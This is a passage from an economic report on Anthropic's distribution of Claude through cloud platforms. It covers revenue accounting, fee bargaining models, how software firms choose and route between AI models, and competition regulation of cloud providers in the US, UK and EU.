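| Profit as a share of revenue | 14% | 17% |

The profit is the same either way, but gross reporting makes the company look larger and less profitable per dollar of revenue. This matters when investors value a company at a multiple of its sales, as they often do with young technology companies.

OpenAI told investors and employees that this practice inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, according to a June 2026 Reuters report that 龙 cites. That would have been an exaggeration for 2025, because removing the $351 million in fees lowers Anthropic's revenue by only 8%. The claim was about right for the first half of 2026, when net reporting would have reduced revenue by 17%, from $16.3 billion to about $13.6 billion, if nearly all the channel fees went to clouds.

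Anthropic replied that it follows accounting rules and reports gross revenue because it is the "principal" in these sales. Futurum Group notes that US rules permit both gross and net reporting. Which method a company must use depends on whether it is the principal. A seller is generally the principal if it controls the service before the customer receives it. Signs of control include setting the price and being responsible for delivery.

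Anthropic can reasonably report Claude sales on Bedrock gross, counting the full amount customers pay as revenue. It sets the price, which strongly supports gross reporting, and it also pays for the computing and sets the terms of sale. The case is weaker on delivery, because AWS operates the model and is the only company that handles the customer's data. The case for gross reporting is clearer for Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates itself.

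OpenAI's complaint is more useful as a warning about comparing the two companies' revenue. When Microsoft sold $100 of GPT on Azure and passed on 20%, OpenAI would have reported $20 of revenue. A $100 sale of Claude on Bedrock adds $100 to Anthropic's revenue. An investor who compared these figures would conclude that Anthropic had sold five times as much, although customers had spent the same amount on each company's models.

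The method of counting revenue also affects how dependent Anthropic appears to be on cloud platforms. They supplied 48% of its gross revenue in the first half of 2026, but about 38% after channel fees are deducted.

### Why Anthropic sets the price

Under ordinary resale, Anthropic would sell Claude to Amazon at a wholesale price, and Amazon would decide what to charge the bank. Each company would add its own markup without considering how much the higher price reduced the other's sales. Economists call this double marginalisation, and it can leave both companies and their customers worse off.

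Suppose 1,000 businesses are interested in a monthly package of model use. The most each would pay is spread evenly between $0 and $100, and each package costs $20 in computing. A developer that sold directly to all of them would earn the most by charging $60, and 400 would buy. If it sold through a reseller instead, its most profitable wholesale price would also be $60, but the reseller would earn the most by charging $80.

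| Arrangement | Price to customer | Buyers | Developer's profit | Platform's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer sells directly to everyone | $60.00 | 400 | $16,000 | none |
| Platform buys at $60 and sets its own price | $80.00 | 200 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Developer sets the price and pays a 20% fee | $62.50 | 375 | $11,250 | $4,688 |

With the fee, customers pay $17.50 less than under resale, and both companies earn more. Joint profit is almost as high as it would be if the developer could reach everyone directly.

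The developer still sets a price slightly above the one that maximizes joint profit, because the platform takes a share of revenue while the developer pays for all the computing. At a price of $62.50, the developer receives $50 and spends $20 of it on computing. Cutting the price to $60 would bring in 25 more buyers and raise joint profit, but the developer would earn slightly less. A higher fee pushes the developer's best price up further, to about $65 at a 35% fee.

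How a platform charges for computing also affects the developer's price. If the platform adds a markup to every token, the developer will treat the markup as a cost and raise its price, which brings back part of the double markup. A flat charge for machines avoids this while the machines have spare capacity, because another request then adds little to the bill. The flat fee that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe could therefore help keep Claude's price on Bedrock down.

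A safety-oriented developer has another reason to want control over its price, which is that a reseller could offer the trusted model at a high price mainly to make the reseller's own cheaper model look like a bargain. Anthropic prevents this by setting the same price on every cloud, although Amazon can still discount its own models.

### How bargaining sets the fee

Control over the price does not determine who keeps the profit. The developer and the platform have to negotiate that, and the result depends largely on what each would earn if they failed to agree. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict how two parties will split a gain. In a common version of his model:

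developer's payoff = d + β(S − d − r)

S is the total profit the two companies make by working together. Without a deal, the developer would earn d and the platform would earn r, which are their outside options. β is the developer's share of the gain from the deal, and runs from 0 to 1. The platform gets the part of S that the developer doesn't.

The formula first gives each company what it could have earned without a deal, then divides the remainder, S − d − r. If the remainder is negative, the companies do better apart and make no deal.

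Nash derived the split from a few conditions, including that the companies leave no profit unclaimed and that two companies in identical positions get equal amounts. He showed that only the split that maximizes the product of the two companies' gains meets all his conditions. The version with β drops the equal-treatment condition, so that one company can be the stronger negotiator.

Suppose customers pay $100 for Claude on Bedrock and the actual computing cost is $40, so S is $60. If the deal ended, customers responsible for 60% of these sales would buy directly from Anthropic, which would earn $36 from them. Amazon would earn $12 by selling other models to some of the rest. The two companies would therefore earn $48 in total without the deal, $12 less than with it. If β is 0.5, they split that $12 equally, so Anthropic receives $42 and Amazon $18.

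| Situation | S | d | r | Developer gets | Platform gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $60 | $36 | $12 | $42 | $18 |
| Weaker direct sales | $60 | $24 | $12 | $36 | $24 |
| Model harder to replace | $60 | $36 | $6 | $45 | $15 |

In the second row, only 40% of sales would move to Anthropic if the deal ended. Amazon gains $6 without improving its service. It might gain more, because some of the customers who no longer followed Anthropic would probably buy another model from Amazon, which would raise r.

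In the third row, customers are less willing to accept a substitute for Claude, so Amazon would earn only $6 without it, and Anthropic gains $3. A more trustworthy model could have this effect even if the developer never raised its price, but only if customers noticed the difference and cared about it. If they believed every model on Bedrock was safe enough, r would stay at $12.

In these examples, Amazon's payoff is the distribution fee plus any profit it makes on computing. An $18 payoff could be an $18 fee with computing sold at cost, or a $10 fee and an $8 profit on computing. The model predicts the total but not the split, so a developer that negotiated only a lower fee could lose the savings through higher computing prices.

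### Who gets a safety premium

If customers become willing to pay $10 more for Claude because they trust it, S rises from $60 to $70. If they would also pay the extra $10 when buying directly, d rises by 60% of that, from $36 to $42. Anthropic then gets $50, which includes $8 of the $10 premium, and Amazon gets $20.

If customers would pay the premium only on Bedrock, perhaps because they rely on Amazon to check the model, d stays at $36. Anthropic gets $47 and Amazon gets $23, splitting the premium equally. A developer gains more when customers trust the model itself than when their trust depends on where they buy it.

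Small developers would keep much less. A new safety-oriented developer with few salespeople might earn only $6 without the platform. With S at $60 and r at $12, it would get $27 and the platform $33. The platform could probably replace an unfamiliar model more easily than it could replace Claude, which would reduce the developer's payoff further. The lower payoff might discourage new developers from spending heavily on safety, even if buyers would pay for it.

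The bargaining model omits contract length and imperfect information, among other factors. Distribution contracts last for years, so a fee may reflect what the companies expected when they negotiated rather than their current bargaining strength. Neither side knows the other's outside option exactly, and the platform may have better information. Amazon sees how its customers use Claude, while Anthropic has to guess how many of them would accept GPT instead.

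β is also hard to measure. In a later theory of bargaining, the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that the side that can better afford to wait tends to get more. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, according to Nolan, so it could survive a long negotiation. A start-up with three months of cash might have to accept the platform's first offer.

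### Selling through several clouds

A developer that sells through several clouds can bargain better with each one, because its customers could move to another cloud if a deal fell through. But Anthropic would also pay a fee on the other cloud, so it would earn less from those customers than from customers who buy directly.

In the example, suppose an extra 10% of Bedrock's sales would move to Microsoft. If Anthropic kept $42 of each $60 in profit there, its outside option in negotiations with Amazon would rise by $4.20, to $40.20, and its payoff from Amazon would rise from $42 to $44.10. If the same customers moved to direct purchases instead, the payoff would rise to $45.

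If Amazon's addition of OpenAI's models raised r from $12 to $18, Anthropic's payoff would fall from $44.10 to $41.10, slightly below where it started. So when every developer distributes more widely, none of them necessarily keeps more of the profit. Customers may benefit most, because they can compare leading models on the cloud they already use.

The rise in Anthropic's fee rate during 2026 is consistent with this, since Amazon gained access to OpenAI's top models in the spring. But the evidence is weak, because the new models reached Bedrock late in the six months that the 35-cent estimate covers, and higher profits on each sale could have raised the fee without any change in bargaining strength.

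### Direct sales and Anthropic's own computers

A direct sales channel helps a developer even with customers who never use it. The more easily a Bedrock customer could buy directly from Anthropic, the less Amazon can charge Anthropic for sales to that customer. In the model with β at 0.5, each extra dollar that Anthropic could earn directly raises its payoff from Amazon by 50 cents. Some spending on a direct sales team can therefore pay for itself through lower platform fees, even if most customers stay on the platform.

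Anthropic still needs computers to serve its direct customers, and Amazon and Google supply many of those computers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic built over several years to move work between clouds and chips. This software makes it harder for any one supplier to weaken Anthropic's direct sales by withholding capacity, but only if another supplier has capacity to spare.

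Anthropic also plans to reduce its dependence on cloud platforms through Anthropic Direct, in which it leases computing from data centres that outside partners provide and manage. Forlini reports $125.2 billion of rent over five-year leases, before interest. Once Anthropic has signed a lease, it owes the rent whether or not it reaches a deal with Amazon. Any spare capacity would make it cheaper to take on customers who left Bedrock, which would strengthen Anthropic's position. But if demand fell, Anthropic would still pay for the unused capacity.

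Anthropic's $110 billion commitment to Amazon also weakens its bargaining position, because it cannot credibly threaten to move all that business elsewhere if Amazon raises its distribution fee. Sean points out that Anthropic pays only as Amazon delivers the capacity. Anthropic therefore would not pay for late machines before they arrive, but it would still be short of computing capacity until then.

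### Platforms that own part of the developer

Amazon's 14.7% stake also affects the bargain, because lowering its fee by $1 would cost it only about 85 cents overall. Adding this to the bargaining model gives:

developer's payoff = d + β(S − d − r) ÷ (1 − q)

q is the share of the developer that the platform owns. With the original figures and q at 0.147, Anthropic's payoff rises from $42 to about $43, and Amazon's direct earnings fall from $18 to about $17. Amazon's investment therefore improves Anthropic's terms, but only slightly. The formula also assumes that Amazon values a dollar of Anthropic's profit as much as a dollar in cash, which is generous because Anthropic may not pay any of it out to shareholders for years.

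Amazon's stake in Anthropic could matter more if a dispute threatened Anthropic's market value. If Amazon's $238.7 billion holding fell by 1%, Amazon would lose about $2.4 billion on paper, nearly as much as all the fees Anthropic paid to channel partners in the first half of the year. Amazon might accept a lower fee to avoid a public dispute that scared other investors.

Amazon's stake in Anthropic is not a reliable reason to expect Amazon to offer it favorable terms. The stake's value can change for reasons unrelated to Bedrock. Fortune (2026) reported that an April filing valued it at about $74 billion on paper, before a new funding round more than doubled Anthropic's valuation. Amazon could also eventually sell its shares and keep the distribution business, and it would then no longer have this reason to favor Anthropic.

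Google's revenue-linked funding could weaken Anthropic's bargaining position. If a dispute with Google Cloud reduced Claude's sales, Anthropic might lose part of the funding as well as the customers. Anthropic would therefore have more to lose from failing to reach a deal, and Google could ask for a higher fee. Anthropic's large cash reserves make the threat less serious than it would be for a smaller developer funded by the platform on similar terms.

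## How software firms choose the models inside their products

When the bank uses AI built into other software, the software's supplier chooses the model and can later replace it. These suppliers, including the makers of office assistants, coding tools and phones, form a second layer of distribution between model developers and users.

### How a software firm tests models

Few software firms publish the tests they use to choose models. Spellbook, whose software drafts and reviews contracts inside Microsoft Word, described some of its tests in an Anthropic customer story, *Spellbook runs 530,000 contract reviews a month with Claude*. The story is marketing, but it describes specific testing methods.

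Spellbook uses a strong model, Claude Fable 5, to draft criteria for a good contract review. Its legal experts check the criteria, and its engineers look for other models that come close to Fable's behaviour. This method probably favours Claude models a little, since a competing model that finds different but valid problems could lose marks unless the experts notice.

Another test measures predictability. Spellbook runs the same review of the same contract ten times and counts how consistently the model flags each problem. Customers had complained that they needed to run a review three or four times to find everything. If a model flags a problem with probability p in each run, the chance of finding it at least once in n runs is:

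1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one run finds the problem 60% of the time, three runs find it 94% of the time. A model that found it 94% of the time in one run could cost almost three times as much per run without costing more overall, even before counting the lawyer's time. Spellbook responded to the complaints by moving its reviews from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.6, which cost about two-thirds more per token. It was therefore willing to pay more for predictable behaviour, but it found that behaviour by testing, and the extra money bought a more capable model from the same developer.

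A software firm cannot detect rare errors from ten runs, but one with many customers can also learn from how they use its product. Spellbook measures how many of its suggestions lawyers accept. If it sent 5% of its 530,000 monthly reviews to each of two models, it would have 26,500 results per model within a month, more than the 15,600 needed to distinguish an error rate of 0.3% from one of 0.5%. The bank would need more than three months of loan files for the same comparison. Acceptance is an imperfect measure because a lawyer may accept a plausible mistake, but a firm with this much evidence has little need to rely on a developer's reputation.

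### Routing and replacement

Software firms rarely use one model for everything. They route each request to the cheapest model that handles it well enough. Spellbook has about 15 set-ups for contract review alone, using Opus 5 for the hardest parts and Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 where speed and tone matter more. Its engineers found Fable more consistent than any Opus model, but Spellbook promises customers zero data retention, which Anthropic did not offer on Fable until September. Price may have mattered too. Fable 5 made up only 8% of businesses' spending on Anthropic's models in July, according to Ramp billing data quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*.

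A router set up to maximise the software firm's profit bases its break-even calculation only on the firm's losses from a bad answer, which are smaller than the user's.

Suppose a firm charges the bank a flat $2 for each of its 10,000 monthly loan files. It can send every file to Claude Fable 5.2 at $1.08 each, or use an open-weight model at 14 cents each for the 8,000 that look simple.

| | Every file to Fable 5.2 | Simple files to an open-weight model |
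|---|---|---|
| The bank pays | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Anthropic receives, before any cloud fee | $10,800 | $2,160 |
| The open-weight model costs | none | $1,120 |
| The software firm keeps | $9,200 | $16,720 |

Routing earns the software firm $7,520 a month and costs Anthropic 80% of its revenue from the product. If the cheaper model's error rate is 0.2 percentage points higher, routing adds 16 errors a month. The bank's loan officers catch four in five of these, and the rest cost the bank $16,000. The firm would lose money by routing only if it bore more than 47% of that loss, through compensation or lost business. Most software contracts make the supplier liable for far less.

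Replacing a model altogether takes more work. The firm's engineers rewrite the instructions given to the model, because wording that works well with one model can work poorly with another, and repeat the tests. If customers' contracts allow it, they can then send copies of live requests to the new model without showing anyone its answers. Next they use it for a small share of users. If those users accept its suggestions as often as before, the engineers move everyone else to the new model and keep the old one as a backup. The product's interface stays the same. Scott Stevenson, Spellbook's chief executive, thinks most of the value his firm adds is in the software around the models, which stays in place when the model changes.

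A developer's reputation can persuade a software firm to test its model, but after that the firm has its own results. Users cannot reward a developer whose name never appears in the product. A model that is measurably more reliable can still earn its developer more, but only on the requests that the router sends to it.

### Copilot

Microsoft built its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, on OpenAI's models. In September 2025 it added Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, first in a research tool and in its software for building agents. Press reports at the time said Microsoft's staff preferred Claude for some tasks, such as making slides.

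At first, Anthropic ran the Claude models used in Microsoft's products outside Microsoft's systems and under its own terms, and a customer's administrator had to allow them. In January 2026 Microsoft made Anthropic a subprocessor, a company that handles customer data on Microsoft's behalf and under Microsoft's contract. Microsoft then switched Claude on by default for most business customers, but left it off in the EU and the UK. The amount Microsoft pays Anthropic for this use is not public.

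Microsoft seems to have added Claude to Copilot because it did some jobs better, but by July the company was reportedly moving from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to its own to cut costs (Wheatley, 2026, *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models*). Trust appears in this case mainly as an obstacle, in the European default.

### Cursor

Cursor, a coding tool made by the company Anysphere, became popular partly by giving programmers access to Claude. In March 2026 it released its own model, Composer 2, at 50 cents per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of the price of Claude Opus 4.6. The announcement did not mention that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. A user found Kimi's name in the software's traffic within a day or so, and Cursor confirmed the connection. According to TechCrunch, Cursor said that only about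 a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the Kimi base, and a co-founder called it a mistake not to have mentioned Kimi. Sacra also lists Kimi K2.5 as the base of the later Composer 2.5.

Kimi K2.5's licence requires a product with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Moonshot said Cursor had access through a commercial arrangement with Fireworks, the hosting company, so Cursor's terms may have differed. The embarrassment suggests that some users care who trained a model. But they had to discover which model Cursor was using from the software's traffic, and by then Cursor had already used an open-weight model for work it could have bought from Anthropic or OpenAI.

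Open-weight models can hold prices down even where software firms don't adopt them, because a firm that could build its own model like Composer can credibly threaten to stop buying from any developer that raises its prices. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models can set the price without winning market share.

Model suppliers can also cut off software firms. SpaceX, the owner of Grok, completed its $60 billion purchase of Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, on August 14. Two weeks later, OpenAI proposed November 12 as the end date for Cursor's access to its models, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Cursor Cutoff* (2026), a post on a small technology blog. Having its own model protects Cursor against losing access to a supplier's models as well as against high prices.

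### Siri

Apple's search for a model to rebuild Siri, its voice assistant, is the case where price reportedly mattered most. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that Apple was considering Anthropic and OpenAI, and that Anthropic wanted several billion dollars a year, rising sharply over time. In November it reported that Apple had judged Anthropic's model better than Google's but chosen Google because the deal made more financial sense. Apple was planning to pay Google about $1 billion a year. The two companies already did business together, and Google had paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine on Apple devices.

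Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement in January 2026. In their statement, they said Apple chose Google's technology because it was the most capable foundation for Apple's models, and they did not mention price. Bloomberg attributed the choice to price, but its account relies on unnamed people, so the conflict between the two explanations remains unresolved. If Bloomberg is right, everything Apple valued in Anthropic's model, including any extra trust, was worth less to Apple than the difference in price.

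Apple also arranged for users to place their trust in Apple rather than in the model's supplier. The companies said that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and private cloud servers, under Apple's privacy standards. A user who trusts Siri with a medical question is relying on Apple's promise, and Apple collects any premium for that promise through the price of the phone.

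### Spellbook

Spellbook has changed its preferred supplier more than once. LawSites (2025) reported that in August 2025 it promoted OpenAI's GPT-5 as the first model to consistently flag many compliance problems that Claude 4 and GPT-4o had missed. A year later it was running mostly Claude models. Jordan Weir, a senior engineer there, cited capability, saying he had moved many features to Anthropic because its models had often been "substantially ahead".

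Anthropic had meanwhile entered Spellbook's market. Fortune (2026) reported that on May 12, 2026, Anthropic released 12 legal plugins and more than 20 integrations with software that law firms use, including one that puts Claude inside Word. Sacra cites a November report in Forbes that Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Claude for Legal launched.

Competition may well have caused the move, but the timing also fits other explanations. Anthropic's customer story mentions Opus 5, which came out on July 24, so Spellbook was still using mostly Claude at least ten weeks after the legal launch. OpenAI's models improved during those months. Anthropic was also refusing further discounts to customers who had used up their purchased tokens, which gave OpenAI an opportunity, according to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*.

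OpenAI didn't offer an escape from competition either. On September 17, it launched Astra for Law, a legal version of its GPT-6 model, along with 26 plugins from legal software firms (Ambrogi, 2026, *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal*). Microsoft, which owns the word processor that Spellbook depends on, followed on October 15 with more than 20 legal skills for Copilot. Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, counted Microsoft as the fourth AI giant to enter the field in five months. Spellbook can choose which rival to pay, but it can't easily avoid paying one unless it turns to open-weight models.

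### Anthropic's largest customers

These decisions matter more to a developer that gets much of its revenue from a few customers. McEachran takes the following shares from Anthropic's prospectus, and the dollar amounts are those shares of the company's total revenue.

| | 2025 | First nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.6 billion | $33.2 billion |
| Largest customers | Two at 12% each | Five at about 25% together, none above 10% |
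| Average for each of them | About $550 million | About $1.7 billion |

Anthropic has not named its two largest customers. VentureBeat identified them in August 2025 as Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and the makers of both products can send requests to other providers' models.

Anthropic came to depend less on any single customer for its revenue, although each of the largest now spends far more. One of the two leading customers of 2025 could have increased its spending sixfold and still fallen below 10% of revenue. The trend continued in the third quarter, when the top five customers supplied 21% of revenue, according to Sacra, compared with roughly 29% in the first half of the year if the same five led in both periods. Anthropic still told investors that it expects to earn a significant portion of its revenue from a limited number of customers, and that some customers' shares may rise.

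### Selling to software firms and competing with them

A model developer can depend less on software firms by selling its own applications. Anthropic, for example, launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Programmers who use it see Anthropic's name, pay Anthropic and get whichever Claude model it provides, so no software firm can route their work to a rival model such as Kimi.

Suppose a programmer uses tokens worth $100 a month at list prices, and they cost Anthropic $40 to serve. Anthropic earns $60 if a coding tool such as Cursor buys the tokens, but only $40 if the programmer buys Anthropic's own subscription for $80. The subscription still earns more on average if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the coding tool would otherwise replace Claude. But the coding tool pays $100 for the tokens and cannot match the $80 subscription without losing money. This gives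 it a strong reason to find a cheaper model, so a subscription meant to protect Anthropic from replacement can make replacement more likely.

By June 2026 Anthropic had introduced 13 industry-specific tools, including agents for financial services, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026), which summarises a report in The Information. Anthropic used to warn customers before launching products that might compete with theirs, but it no longer always did. It also said it would degrade one of its Mythos models when customers used it to develop their own AI software or hardware. A software firm may trust Claude to read a contract accurately and still doubt that Anthropic will be a dependable supplier, and good results on safety tests don't remove that doubt.

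Opinion had been calmer a few months earlier. Legal Geek's *AI game plans* reports that a Claude plugin drove down legal technology shares in February, before investors and software companies concluded that Anthropic wanted to partner more than compete. An Anthropic representative later similarly told Semafor that "Claude Code didn’t kill Replit and Cursor", two coding tools that have continued to grow. Semafor asks whether AI developers might earn more by helping companies do their own work than by competing with them, but there is still little evidence on this.

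An AI developer's entry into a software firm's market can even bring that firm new customers. Sacra's *AI Headlines Lifted Spellbook Demos* reports that lawyers' requests for Spellbook demonstrations rose from about 200 a week in December to 450 after the news about Claude's legal tools. The figures come from Spellbook and cover requests, not sales. A software firm can gain users from one developer's publicity and then serve them with another developer's model.

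### When users know the supplier

Some software firms advertise the models they use. Spellbook's *Get Claude for Law* says lawyers find that Claude's drafts need less editing than ChatGPT's, though it also promotes a product that works with both. Since December 2024, Siri has been able to pass questions to ChatGPT, which it identifies by name, with the user's permission. Cursor lets programmers choose a model from a list. In these cases, the model developer's reputation can influence users directly, and a software firm that quietly substituted another model would risk embarrassment like Cursor's over Kimi.

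EU data protection rules also require a software firm that processes personal data for a bank to get the bank's authorisation before passing the data to another company. If the authorisation is general, the firm must tell the bank before it adds or replaces such companies, so that the bank can object. A bank could use that right to reject a model developer it distrusts, but only if the developer handles the data. Amazon handles the data on Amazon Bedrock, so a software firm that runs Claude or Qwen there has to name only Amazon.

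A bank can go further and specify the model in its contract. It could require the software firm in the earlier example to use Fable 5.2 for every file. The firm would lose $7,520 a month in routing savings, or about 75 cents a file, while the bank would avoid errors that cost it $1.60 a file. An extra charge between 75 cents and $1.60 a file would leave both better off, and Anthropic would regain the revenue it lost to routing.

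The bank would still have to check that the firm kept its promise. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that can prove cryptographically which model produced an answer without revealing the model's parameters. Sacra notes that Anthropic has no plans to deploy it, so for now the bank would have to rely on audits and the software firm's assurances.

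## What competition authorities have done about cloud power

Competition authorities in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have all investigated the large cloud platforms since 2023. So far, only the EU's Data Act puts binding limits on all of these platforms. The table shows the position as of December 8, 2026.

| Measure | Companies covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU Data Act | All cloud providers selling in the EU | In force; charges for switching end on January 12, 2027 |
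| EU Digital Markets Act | Amazon and Microsoft | Clouds designated; duties start in June 2027; Amazon plans to go to court |
| UK offers on data transfer | Amazon and Microsoft | Available now, but voluntary |
| UK designation of Microsoft's business software | Microsoft | Proposed; decision expected in 2027 |
| US report on AI partnerships | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI | Findings only |

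### The US report on AI partnerships

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. FTC staff published their report on January 17, 2025. By the FTC's count, the cloud firms had invested more than $20 billion in Anthropic and OpenAI.

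The staff found that the developers had to spend much of this money on their investor's cloud, and that some deals gave the investor exclusive rights or a say in the developer's decisions. MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025) lists effects on other companies' access to computing power and engineers among the report's concerns. The staff also worried that developers would struggle to leave their partner's cloud and the partner could see sensitive technical and business information. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said such partnerships could "create lock-in, deprive start-ups of key AI inputs".

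The report presented these as possible effects, not existing harm. Anthropic later gave its investors a similar warning about what cloud providers can see.

The FTC did not order the companies to change anything. Two of its five commissioners dissented from part of the report. One of them stressed AI's promise for innovation, growth and productivity in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), and he became the agency's chairman three days later. The next day, Microsoft relaxed its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing. The report may have added some pressure, but OpenAI needed more computers than Microsoft could supply, which is enough to explain the change.

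### Whether cloud investment increased competition

Microsoft responded to the FTC that its partnership with OpenAI had made possible one of the world's most successful AI start-ups. This argument is serious because, when Microsoft first invested in 2019, few other investors would have put $1 billion into a research laboratory with hardly any revenue. A bank can now choose between Claude, GPT and Gemini. Without money and computers from cloud firms, the best models might all have come from companies that already owned large data centres, such as Google.

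Nobody can observe what would have happened without those deals. Other investors might have invested later or on different terms, and Anthropic has since raised large sums from other investors. The argument also justifies the investments better than the conditions attached to them. If a developer must spend most of a $1 billion investment on the investor's cloud, the investor is partly selling computing in exchange for shares. A young developer may accept such a condition because it has no alternative, and still be bound by it years later when it has alternatives. The investor can reply that it would not have taken the risk without some exclusivity, so a ban on such terms might have prevented some early deals.

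The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships under merger law. By March 2025, it had decided that none of them qualified for a full investigation, so the investments stood. Even if the investments increased competition among model developers, they did little to increase it among cloud providers, the subject of the CMA's other inquiry.

### The UK cloud investigation

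The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its cloud investigation in October 2023 and finished it on July 31, 2025. Its *Summary of final decision* (2025) concluded that competition was "not working well". UK customers were spending £10.5 billion a year on cloud services, according to City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful” cloud dominance by Microsoft*. ARY News' *Microsoft faces second major UK investigation* puts Amazon's and Microsoft's shares at around 30% to 40% each and Google's at 5% to 10%. The CMA also found that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year.

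Switching clouds was difficult partly because of egress fees, the charges for moving data out of a cloud, and technical differences between clouds. The CMA's other main finding concerned Microsoft, which, according to the law firm Macfarlanes, charges Amazon and Google much more for some of its business software than it charges Azure customers for the same products. If, for example, Amazon must pay $120 for a database licence that an Azure customer gets for $100, it has to absorb the extra $20 or pass it on to its customers. The CMA also looked at committed-spend discounts but did not conclude that they harmed competition.

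The inquiry group could have imposed remedies itself but instead recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", a designation under a newer law that lets the CMA write rules for a particular company. Microsoft objected that the cloud market "has never been so dynamic and competitive", according to *U.K. Watchdog Doubles Down on AWS, Microsoft Competition Concerns Under New Tech*. AWS called the proposed action unwarranted.

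On March 31, 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority accepted commitments from AWS and Microsoft on egress fees (charges for moving data out of a cloud) and on making their services work with other clouds. Tech Policy Press describes the commitments as non-binding. According to The Stack, AWS offered free data transfer to UK customers who switch individual services without leaving its cloud. Microsoft had already dropped the charge for customers leaving Azure, and it extended free transfers to those made over its own private network.

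The CMA opened a designation case into Microsoft's business software in May and proposed a designation on October 16. It has not opened one against Amazon. The Microsoft case covers five activities, and the CMA may later consider cloud licensing and AI features, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). Adshead (2026), in *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses*, counts 25 organisations in favour. One of them, the Open Cloud Coalition, estimates a cost to the public sector of £60 million a year, but its members include Google, which would gain from cheaper Microsoft licences.

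Such a remedy would mainly help Amazon and Google win customers from Azure. Anthropic sells Claude on all three clouds, so many of its customers would just buy it from a different one. A rule on AI features could matter more to the software firms that Anthropic supplies. Spellbook's contract tool, for instance, competes with Microsoft's Copilot inside Word.

In October, the CMA (2026) said that steps beyond the voluntary offers could improve customers' choice, and on November 19 it asked for evidence about two technical barriers. One is identity and access management, which controls who can open which files. The other is Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many computers. A bank moving its loan system would have to rebuild its file permissions, so work on identity and access management could reduce a much larger cost than the egress fee.

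### The EU Data Act

The EU went further than the UK on switching charges. Its Data Act has applied since September 12, 2025, to cloud providers of every size. Providers can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave, and must normally complete the move within another 30 days. They may currently charge only what the switch costs them, and from January 12, 2027, they may not charge for switching at all.

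That ban covers customers who move from one provider to another. Providers can still charge customers who use two clouds at the same time for data transfers, but no more than the provider's own cost. A bank that keeps its files on AWS and sends them to a model elsewhere is usually in this second group.

The three large platforms had already acted on some of this. They dropped egress fees for departing customers in 2024, and Google later offered free transfers to EU and UK customers that use several clouds. In a news report carried by Euronext, an AWS spokesperson argued against further EU rules, calling the Data Act "comprehensive cloud regulation" and saying that another layer would undermine European competitiveness.

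The Data Act hardly affects committed spend. It does not treat early-termination penalties as switching charges, so a provider can let a customer take its data for free and still demand payment under the contract.

### Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is the EU's law for very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. The usual test for a gatekeeper includes having 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. No cloud service had met this test, partly because clouds sell through company contracts, which make individual users hard to count (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*). The European Commission can also designate a service as a gatekeeper after an investigation, and it opened investigations into AWS and Azure in November 2025.

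In June, the European Commission issued preliminary findings on Amazon and Microsoft, based partly on high switching costs and the companies' large, settled customer bases (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). The Commission also found that the two companies' AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". This suggests that Amazon and Microsoft need leading models to sell their other cloud services. Amazon would then lose other cloud sales as well as sales of Claude if it fell out with Anthropic, which strengthens Anthropic's position.

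On December 8, 2026, the European Commission confirmed the designation of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act. The companies have six months to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*). Kirkwood puts the maximum fine at 10% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover. She also puts AWS's share of the world cloud market at 28%, Azure's at 21% and Google Cloud's at 14%.

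*Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU's Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (Foo, 2026) reports that Amazon said it would challenge the decision in court, while Microsoft complained that regulators were ignoring Google's growing power. Some campaigners who favour the designations agree with Microsoft about Google. The Open Markets Institute wants the Commission to investigate Google Cloud because Google can combine it with its search, video and AI businesses.

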